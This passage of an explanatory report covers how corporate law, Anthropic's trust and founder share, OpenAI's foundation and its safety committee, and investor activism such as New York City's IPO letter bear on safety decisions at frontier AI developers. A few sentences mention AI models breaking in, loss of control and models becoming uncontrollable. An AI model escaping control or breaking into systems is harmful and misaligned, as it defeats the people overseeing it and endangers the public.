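A board can satisfy its duty of oversight with regular reports, a committee that reads them and a response to serious warnings. It may hear all the evidence and still release the model, if the release is legal. Shareholders generally sue only after the company has lost money. Any damages go to the company, which might not survive a catastrophe, rather than to the people its model has hurt.

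The duty also depends on what the statutes cover. As Bot Mutiny describes the New York law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins by AI models that became public in July injured nobody, so companies might not always have to report similar ones. A board that ignored such break-ins would have a better defense than one that ignored a legal deadline, though shareholders could still rely on *Marchand*.

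Congress could weaken this link between safety law and directors' duties. It had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that all three states would accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards for some of their requirements. Directors would have to oversee compliance with any federal safety rules that replaced the state laws, but if Congress canceled the state laws without replacing them, much of the duty to oversee AI safety would disappear.

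### What a public benefit corporation changes

The duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention to safety, but it does not let them accept lower profits for the public's sake. A public benefit corporation (PBC) does, because Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its board to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public benefit. An AI developer organized as a PBC could delay a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, and say openly that shareholders will earn less as a result.

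Directors may weigh safety against profit and put safety first. They meet their duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning stock in the company gives a director a conflict of interest only if it would in an ordinary corporation.

| Reason the board gives for delaying a model | Ordinary Delaware corporation | PBC |
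|---|---|---|
| An accident could ruin the company | Protected | Protected |
| Shareholders' other investments would suffer, though the company would lose by waiting | Uncertain | Probably protected, as part of the balance |
| The public would be safer, though shareholders would lose money | Probably a breach of duty | Protected |
| A director's other company would gain | Not protected if most directors who approve have such an interest | Not protected for directors with that interest |

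The statute protects a reckless board almost as well. Directors who study the dangers, weigh them against revenue and a rival's progress, and release the model anyway have also made a balancing decision. A court would intervene only if no sensible person could have approved it. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that because experts disagree so much about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The balancing rule therefore requires directors to consider the public but leaves the decision to them.

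The public cannot enforce even that much. A PBC's directors do not owe someone a duty merely because she would benefit from the stated purpose or is affected by the company's conduct. For example, a stated purpose of developing AI safely for humanity gives members of the public no claim against the directors. Someone injured by the company can still bring an ordinary injury lawsuit, but she cannot sue the directors for failing to balance her interests.

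Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Before Anthropic listed in November, 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion at the offering price. Now about 24,100 shares at that price would meet the minimum. PKA, the Danish pension fund, would meet it many times over.

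Shareholders could still rarely get damages. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so a company's charter can excuse directors from paying. Shareholders would be more likely to get an injunction. The statute also lets a charter treat such a failure as disloyalty. An AI developer could add that clause to make its promise more enforceable, though it might then find it harder to recruit directors.

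A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and factual information based on those standards. But the board picks the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone outside check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

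No Delaware court appears to have held that a board broke the balancing rule since the law took effect in 2013. This is weak evidence that boards have balanced well, because most PBCs are private and few of their shareholders own the 2% needed to sue. Investors with large stakes also tend to care about returns, so the first serious suit against an AI developer may well accuse the board of too much caution. The protection for informed and disinterested decisions would then benefit the public by helping to shield directors who chose safety.

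Ordinary public companies have shown little interest in becoming public benefit corporations. Rissman knows of only two that have converted, the software company Veeva Systems and the drug maker United Therapeutics, and none has done so since 2021. That year shareholders voted on fifteen proposals asking companies to convert. Most got 2% to 3% of the vote, and the highest result was 12%, at Yelp.

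### How a company drops the status

The board's freedom to favor the public lasts only as long as the company remains a PBC. Delaware's 2017 law, listed in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), had a section on special votes that required two-thirds of the shares to approve giving up PBC status. Legislators removed that requirement in 2020. A company can now usually drop the status by amending its charter, which takes the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

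Elon Musk's xAI used a similar exit in Nevada, where it had incorporated in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the form. By May 9, 2024 it had given up the status, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI had not publicly announced the change, which became widely known more than a year later.

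xAI's case does not show that its directors became less careful, because a benefit corporation's board could lawfully have made the same decisions about its models. What the company lost was the legal protection for putting safety ahead of profit, along with the duty to consider the public at all. A controlling shareholder can make that change whenever caution becomes expensive. Investors and employees who rely on the status should therefore check who has the votes to end it. A charter can require a larger majority or the consent of an independent body, and some AI developers have written such safeguards.

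### The British compromise

British company law requires every board to consider the public to some extent. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way she believes, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and must "have regard" to matters including long-term consequences, employees, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that adopt AI, sorts the world's codified duties into four types, from pure shareholder primacy to full stakeholder value, and places section 172 in the second, "enlightened shareholder value." A British AI developer's directors must therefore consider public safety, but must put the company's long-term success first if the two conflict. They can put safety first if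 the company's constitution gives it a purpose beyond its shareholders' benefit, because section 172 then requires them to pursue that purpose. Enforcement is as weak as in Delaware. Employees and the public cannot sue under the section, and the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, a shareholder, proceed against Shell's board. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind's British company, so there is no outside shareholder who could try to sue.

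## What duties have Anthropic and OpenAI written for their directors?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run their businesses through Delaware public benefit corporations, so the statute already lets their directors put safety ahead of profit. Each company has also added its own rules, which come closer than any statute to redefining directors' duties around AI risk. Anthropic kept the statutory duty but changed who chooses the directors. OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general to change the duty itself, so its directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety.

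### What Anthropic's directors must weigh

Anthropic's directors owe the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's board, and the company's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic says it aims to be a company that "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". That wording does not rank safety above profit.

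Suppose outside testers ask for four more weeks with a new model because it might help someone make a pathogen, and the delay would cost $5 billion in sales. Anthropic's directors must consider both the danger and the lost sales. An informed and disinterested board could then lawfully delay the model or release it.

Anthropic warns investors that safety may cost them money. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company decides on each release case by case, and that after assessing a model's dangers it may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The warning has some legal value, because a shareholder who bought after reading it would struggle to claim that the company betrayed her by delaying a release.

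Mowshowitz complained that the filing barely mentions existential risk, and he thinks Anthropic also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He finds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to build better models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A director who accepted that forecast could conclude that the mission requires speed and, in good conscience, release the model early.

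### The trust that elects most of the board

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law lets directors favor the public but gives the public no say in choosing them. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who advised the company, describes it as a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of a beneficiary. In an ordinary trust, a beneficiary can sue a trustee who misuses the money, but Anthropic's trust has no beneficiary who could sue.

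The trustees' main power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets them elect and remove most of the directors. Anthropic phased this power in, starting with one director out of five. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, it announced on April 14, 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The trust now has authority over four of seven seats, "subject to specified procedures", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders To Keep 50.1% Voting Control After IPO* (2026). Sharma adds that one of the four seats needs additional approvals.

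The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it did not have one in early October. It had left one of its four seats vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. Of the other six directors, the trust had chosen three and the shareholders three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

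Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company's success. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees serving in October: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. His criticism has limited force when the trustees are choosing directors, which is their main job, but it has more when they must judge a risk themselves, as Anthropic sometimes asks them to do under its safety policy.

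The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor the public can vote them out. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice, and they receive advance notice of certain important board decisions.

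### What the founders' share controls

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, whose one Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw.

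The Class F share carries no claim on profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Giving that equity away would not reduce their control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust, whose own share has no expiry date, to run the company after that.

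Whether the founders or the trust's directors matter more depends on the decision. The board decides whether to release a model, without a shareholder vote. If the trust's four directors agreed to delay a model, the founders could not use their 50.1% to reverse the decision. Dropping PBC status needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors could refuse to propose it and the founders could vote it down. Anthropic tells public shareholders that they could do neither, and that Nasdaq's rules treat the company as a "controlled company".

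Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI as votes on specified protections. One of those protections appears to be the trust.

### Who can end Anthropic's trust?

For years the most serious criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was that investors could abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, said that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or cancel the trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gave part of the answer from the company's charter, under which changing the trust's rights required a special threshold of stockholder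 votes and the support of at least 75% of the board.

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Its account of the trust describes these "failsafe" provisions, which the company defended as a precaution because the trust was an experiment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the arrangement.

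According to loops, the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gave stockholders no way to override the trust, so any such power must lie in the trust agreement. Anthropic then published the agreement with its October filing, which resolved the complaint about secrecy.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, the listing has moved the power to dismiss the trust from investors to the people who run the company and work there. Fund managers who wanted faster releases could not remove the trust without the founders' support. But the trust would be weakest when the trustees believed the founders themselves were being reckless, which is when an independent check matters most.

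According to Sharma, the trustees, the company and the Founder LLC can each enforce the trust's terms. Outside shareholders can too, but only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power for a year and keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. That percentage leaves out the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.

At the offering price, all of Anthropic's shares except Amazon's and Google's nonvoting stakes were worth roughly $795 billion. A tenth of the votes would have cost up to about $80 billion, seven times the value of the Nvidia stake that CalPERS reported in June. A group of very large funds could buy that much, but a single pension fund could not. The one-tenth threshold applies only to the trust agreement, and a much lower one applies to suits over the board's balancing.

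### Who signs off on a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, ordinarily leaves decisions to management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model is acceptable. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

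An important exception applies when Anthropic's decision relies heavily on the argument that releasing a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risks. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. This is the excuse that competition makes most tempting, and the exception gives the trustees a direct say instead of an indirect one through their directors.

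Sharma says investors should still ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure the company obtains the approvals before it goes ahead. Anthropic can also revise its own policy. SB 53 holds the company to its published framework, but only until it publishes a new one.

Anthropic also goes beyond the statute by promising to report publicly on itself every year. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress toward five goals, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. The trust contributes a closing commentary. The report shows how Anthropic defines success, but Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress.

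### OpenAI's rule against considering money

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped what investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

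A charity can't change its purpose or dispose of its assets as freely as a company can, and state attorneys general enforce those limits. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began a review of OpenAI in October 2024, and California's Rob Bonta also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

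Both attorneys general let the revised plan proceed in October 2025, on conditions. The for-profit arm became a PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Investors' returns are no longer capped, as Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* emphasizes.

One condition in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that OpenAI's charter must require its directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states the same rule in nearly the same words. On other matters, such as pricing or hiring, directors still balance interests as they ordinarily would in a public benefit corporation.

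In the example of the four-week delay, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $5 billion in lost sales, even if the extra testing served humanity only slightly. The ordinary PBC balance permits directors to reason this way but does not require it.

OpenAI's rule reverses the ordinary corporate rule for safety decisions, so that money can count only as a means to the mission. It still leaves the directors plenty of room. A mission to benefit humanity does not necessarily favor delay, since a director may sincerely believe that an earlier release will speed up medical research and save lives. She may also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, so lost sales matter to the mission. A court would find it hard to tell a director who honestly reasons this way from one who is looking for an excuse.

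Directors must also decide what counts as a safety issue. Almost every model release is also a commercial decision, so a board could call it a product launch and apply the usual balance. The California text expressly covers everything the foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides in that role, and the company board's decisions on the same matters. Once the committee takes up a release, directors can't easily claim that the rule does not apply. In Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a coalition of critics welcomed this term as a critical foundation for the rest.

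A shareholder might also challenge the rule itself. It relies on a section of Delaware law that lets a charter change how a board manages the company, and she could argue that a charter can't remove one side of the balance the PBC statute requires. The company could reply that directors still strike that balance across the whole business, and that investors accepted the charter when they bought their shares. The company's argument looks stronger, but no court appears to have considered either.

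### The foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation has more control over its company's board than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. The foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue other shares that can vote on directors.

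The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a danger, and it can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's risk limits. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member. Anthropic has no equivalent outside body with express power to stop a model.

The foundation's directors also owe different duties from the company's directors. Under the California agreement, the foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the foundation, the mission and "the public beneficiaries" of the nonprofit. A member of the public who worries about OpenAI's models is therefore a legal beneficiary of the foundation's board, which oversees the company, but not of the company's own board.

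Many of the same people may sit on both boards. The attorneys general required only that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on how their two sets of duties differ, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

The foundation can also give up its power. California's terms on control last as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to keep the shares.

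### What the attorneys general can enforce

Someone has to represent the public beneficiaries because they can't each sue. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and Jennings's office identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". No official has a comparable role at Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

California has the more detailed powers. Members of the foundation's mission committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors or a move out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to examine such a proposal at the foundation's expense. If the two sides dispute the terms, a San Francisco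 court decides. The agreement ends only if both consent in writing.

These terms give an attorney general rights to information and to a hearing, but no veto. An attorney general who opposed a proposed change would have three weeks to negotiate or persuade a judge to stop it. The terms also give the state no power over individual releases. If the committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved it in good faith, the attorney general would have to show that the foundation's directors had breached their duties. Charity directors receive much of the same deference as company directors.

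Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding promises, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money for. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The trial therefore did not establish whether the restructuring broke those promises, and enforcement remains largely with the two attorneys general.

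Going public could put pressure on the companies' terms. Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, and OpenAI was widely expected to follow. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) described a race between the two to go public. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms because its structure was depressing its valuation. When valuing the shares, public investors would at least have to account for a rule that forbids directors to consider them in some of the company's most expensive decisions.

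| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must weigh on safety | Shareholders' money, people the company affects and the stated benefit | The mission alone |
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share decides the rest | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who can stop a release | Management or the board, with the trust's approval needed in some cases | Also the foundation's safety committee |
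| Who can go to court | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million worth over the balance; trustees, the company, the founders or 10% holders over the trust | Two attorneys general over the foundation's duties; shareholders over the balance |
| Who can undo the arrangement | On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together | The foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general |

### Will the guardians hold?

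Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit did try once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had an undisputed legal right to fire him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

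That episode supports Weissman's conclusion better than his own reason does. It is also relevant to Anthropic, because employees often own shares or options and admire the founders. If Anthropic's trust replaced the company's directors to force a pause, employees could resist by threatening to leave, and their Class E votes may also give them a formal way to resist.

Critics also object that the duties leave directors too much discretion. Neither company has bound its directors to a measurable limit, such as a probability of disaster above which they must not release a model. One reply is that nobody can yet measure such a probability reliably, so a fixed limit would be arbitrary or tempt directors to adjust the estimate. Choosing who decides and removing their financial motives may work better than a precise rule that no one knows how to apply. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust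 took this approach. But a trustee without shares can still misjudge the danger, defer to a founder she admires, or accept the argument that a rival would do worse.

The opposite worry is that a guardian might be too strong. A 2026 paper that Fortune describes compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states then sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings, and in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business over the board's objections. The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. The board could impose costs on Unilever's shareholders, and the two sides had no agreed way to end the arrangement.

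The comparison fits OpenAI only in part. Its foundation appoints the company's whole board, so it can replace directors who defy it instead of suing them. It also owns about a quarter of the company and would bear that share of the cost of an unnecessary delay. But the safety committee can halt a release that investors have paid for, and those investors have no vote on the committee's members.

The paper prefers Anthropic's model because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, although it does not think Anthropic has resolved the conflict between mission and profit. This power lets investors remove a trust that becomes incompetent or captured, which may make them more willing to invest. It also means the trust survives only while it does not cost them too much. If Mowshowitz is right about the October filing, people who bought Anthropic's shares in November can't use this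 power without the founders' support.

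## What can investors in a frontier AI company do to favor caution?

Outside shareholders have little formal say over safety at Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can still ask for caution. For example, on October 14, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, sent a letter urging Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause the share sale until the company had dealt with the dangers it was warning about.

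Levine is an investment adviser to, custodian of and trustee of the city's five public pension funds. The funds provide retirement benefits to more than 750,000 people, including teachers, police officers and firefighters. They managed $330 billion at the end of August, according to Eastmoney's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026).

Levine drew much of his argument from Anthropic's own statements. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported that in June, days after filing confidentially for its listing, the company said "it would be good for the world" to have the option to slow AI development. In September a spokesperson called for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Levine replied that a company in favor of caution should also be cautious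 about when it sells its shares. He cited how serious Amodei's concern was that some models could become uncontrollable, according to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026).

The city had about $7 million tied to Anthropic, or 0.002% of the funds' assets. Levine's office expected that amount to grow once Anthropic joined the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares in which the funds invest.

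By October 16 Anthropic had begun communicating with Levine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). Ten days later it filed papers showing how much control its founders would keep. In early November Levine renewed his objections about the company's safety and governance, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, five weeks after his letter. He did not get the pause, and neither side has announced any other result from the talks.

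### An argument about one company's value

According to Eastmoney's *纽约主计长因安全问题敦促Anthropic暂缓IPO计划* (2026), Levine warned that a catastrophic safety incident after Anthropic's IPO could sharply lower its share price. He wanted the company to build governance that matched the risks, including loss of control and misuse of its tools.

This was legally the safest argument Levine could have chosen. Trustees may act on a danger to an investment's value, such as a badly built dam at a mining company, so he did not need to show that caution would benefit the rest of the portfolio or humanity.

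The possible loss on Anthropic's shares is a weaker financial argument for caution than the possible damage to the whole portfolio. Suppose New York City's pension funds held $500 million of Anthropic through the index and the shares became worthless. The funds would lose 0.15% of their assets, and members would still receive their fixed pensions. A disaster large enough to destroy Anthropic could do far more damage to the city's other investments. The NYC Comptroller's May report, *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future*, described the funds as "invested across every level of the AI economic stack" and named the threat of AI going rogue. However, courts are less used to arguments about damage to a whole portfolio.

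A pause in the share sale would not by itself have made any model safer. Anthropic could instead have raised money from private investors, who had given it $65 billion in May. A pause might also have left outsiders with less information, because the sale forced the company to disclose its risks and the terms of its trust.

The better argument for a pause is that investors have more bargaining power before a listing, because the company needs them to buy its shares and may change its rules to attract them. After the listing, it already has their money. Levine could reasonably have thought that a delay would get him better governance even if it did not directly improve safety.

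### The SpaceX letter

Levine had tried this approach in the spring with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. In a letter dated May 13, he joined Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, and Marcie Frost, the head of CalPERS. Together they represented more than $1 trillion. They objected to terms reported in the press, under which Musk would keep super-voting shares forever, have an effective veto over his own dismissal, and make shareholders take their claims to private arbitration (NYC Comptroller, 2026).

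The three officials asked for one vote per share, or at least an expiry date for the super-voting shares. They also wanted a board with an independent majority, a chair other than the chief executive, an end to compulsory arbitration, and independent review of SpaceX's dealings with Musk's other companies. All of these requests concerned investors' rights rather than AI safety, though an independent board might be more willing to stop a dangerous project.

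Levine said they received no reply (Bloomberg, 2026), and Musk went into the June listing with roughly 80% of the votes. Large pension funds objected to two AI listings in one year, but both companies found plenty of other buyers.

Companies that spend heavily may have to raise more money from investors. Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Each new sale of shares would give investors another chance to ask for conditions that favor caution.

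SOC Investment Group works with union-sponsored pension funds. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, it wrote on October 21 to the banks managing Anthropic's sale, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, and urged them to postpone the sale. On November 10 it advised prospective investors to be cautious.

Banks have a legal reason to read such letters. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the banks that sell shares through a misleading prospectus. The banks' main defense is that they investigated properly, and ignoring a specific warning would weaken that defense. But the Act covers misleading statements, not dangerous products, and Anthropic had described the dangers at length.

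### Private conversations with companies

Shareholders usually start with engagement, meaning letters to and meetings with a company's managers and directors. The legal risk is small if the cost is reasonable and the investor has a financial reason for engaging. But in February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, said that an investor with more than 5% of a company might have to file fuller disclosures if it made its support for directors depend on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly suspended their meetings with companies.

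American pension funds have talked to companies about AI, but mostly about subjects other than catastrophic risk. DiNapoli's office asked 100 companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, to be more open about how they use AI in their workforces, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul, DiNapoli want more information on AI’s threat and benefits* (2026). CalSTRS, the California teachers' fund, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about jobs in sectors such as retail and healthcare, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). The asset manager Federated Hermes deliberately concentrates on businesses that build applications with AI rather than on frontier model developers.

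Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, expects companies to put extra controls on AI systems that could pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes" and to let outsiders verify and audit their systems. A frontier developer could meet these expectations without delaying a model, and so without losing customers to a less careful rival. But companies don't have to meet them, and Majority Action reports no case in which an investor's request changed how a developer trained or released a model.

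### Proposals on the company's ballot

Shareholders who fail to persuade a company privately can put a proposal to a shareholder vote. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. Under the thresholds the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder qualifies after owning $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. At Anthropic's offering price, $25,000 bought 302 shares. Anyone who bought them in the offering will reach one year of ownership in November 2027, so public investors will probably have to wait until the 2028 annual meeting to put a proposal to a vote.

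Most shareholder proposals are requests, so even a majority vote rarely binds the board. A company may also leave proposals about its ordinary business out of its proxy statement. It could probably exclude a request to hold back a particular model until outside testers finish. A request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous models would have a better chance of being included.

The rule may not survive in this form. SEC staff used to tell companies whether they agreed with leaving out a proposal. In November 2025 they mostly stopped doing so for the season that ran to September 2026, leaving companies to decide for themselves and shareholders to sue if they disagreed. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make nonbinding proposals, and rewriting the rule has been on the agency's agenda since 2025. Lander, Levine's predecessor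 as comptroller, told a House committee that Republicans were "seeking to gut Rule 14a-8".

State law can also make it harder for shareholders to make proposals. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require a shareholder to hold $1 million of shares, or 3% of the votes, before making one. Levine opposed ExxonMobil's plan to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas because he thought it would "ultimately disenfranchise shareholders", according to Chief Investment Officer's *New York City Comptroller Warns Texas Move Would Disenfranchise Exxon Shareholders*.

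Shareholders voted on 18 AI-related proposals in the 2025 season. Majority Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger shareholder oversight, counted eight that won more than 20% of the independent vote, which leaves out insiders, and five that won more than 30%. In 2024, proposals from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, asking for reports on the use of AI won about 43% at Netflix and 37% at Apple. These are good results for proposals that management opposed, but "AI-related" covers any use of the technology, and a shareholder who wants to know how Netflix uses AI to write scripts may not want to slow a frontier developer.

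Shareholder proposals often achieve more when investors withdraw them in exchange for a commitment than when they go to a vote. The NYC Comptroller's *Corporate Governance and Responsible Investment* reports that in fiscal 2025 New York City's funds submitted proposals at 27 companies and withdrew 16 after the companies agreed to act. Those that reached a vote averaged 16% support, down from 21% the year before. A company may make a modest promise to avoid a public argument, even if it expects to win the vote.

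On November 30, 2026, SOC Investment Group announced proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much revenue it would need for a competitive return on what it has spent. The group did not ask about catastrophic risk in any of the proposals, although it notes elsewhere that even the leading developers acknowledge risks that may be existential.

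Asking for a report on returns makes sense because a trustee can vote for it without worrying about her duty of loyalty, and a skeptic about AI dangers might vote for it too. The report could even encourage caution indirectly if it showed that the race to build data centers was losing money, but high returns would give shareholders a reason to ask for more speed.

### How founders' votes shrink a result

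Founders' votes count toward a proposal's official result, so strong support among everyone else can look like a heavy defeat. If insiders hold a share *k* of the votes and oppose the proposal, and a fraction *s* of the other votes support it, the official result is

*s × (1 − k)*

Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta. If 30% of the other votes favored a proposal he opposed, the company would report about 12% support.

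The result also determines whether shareholders can try again. A company may refuse to print a proposal if similar ones within the past five years won less than 5% of the vote if voted on once, 15% if voted on twice, or 25% if voted on three or more times.

| Company | Insiders' votes | Official result if 30% of other votes say yes | Share of other votes needed for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controlling shareholder | 0% | 30% | 25% |
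| Anthropic | At least 50.1% | 15% at most | At least 50% |
| Meta | About 61% | About 12% | About 64% |
| SpaceX | About 80% | About 6% | Impossible |

Even if every outside shareholder at SpaceX supported a safety proposal, it would get only about 20% of the vote, and the company could leave it off the ballot after it had been voted on three times.

Investors who lose a vote can still embarrass the board, and directors who want to recruit staff or sell more shares may respond. At companies with a controlling founder, public investors have only this kind of indirect influence.

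### Votes against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors they hold responsible for poor oversight. This worked at ExxonMobil in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02% of the shares, won three of the twelve board seats. BlackRock and other large shareholders supported it, and Exxon had no controlling shareholder who could block it.

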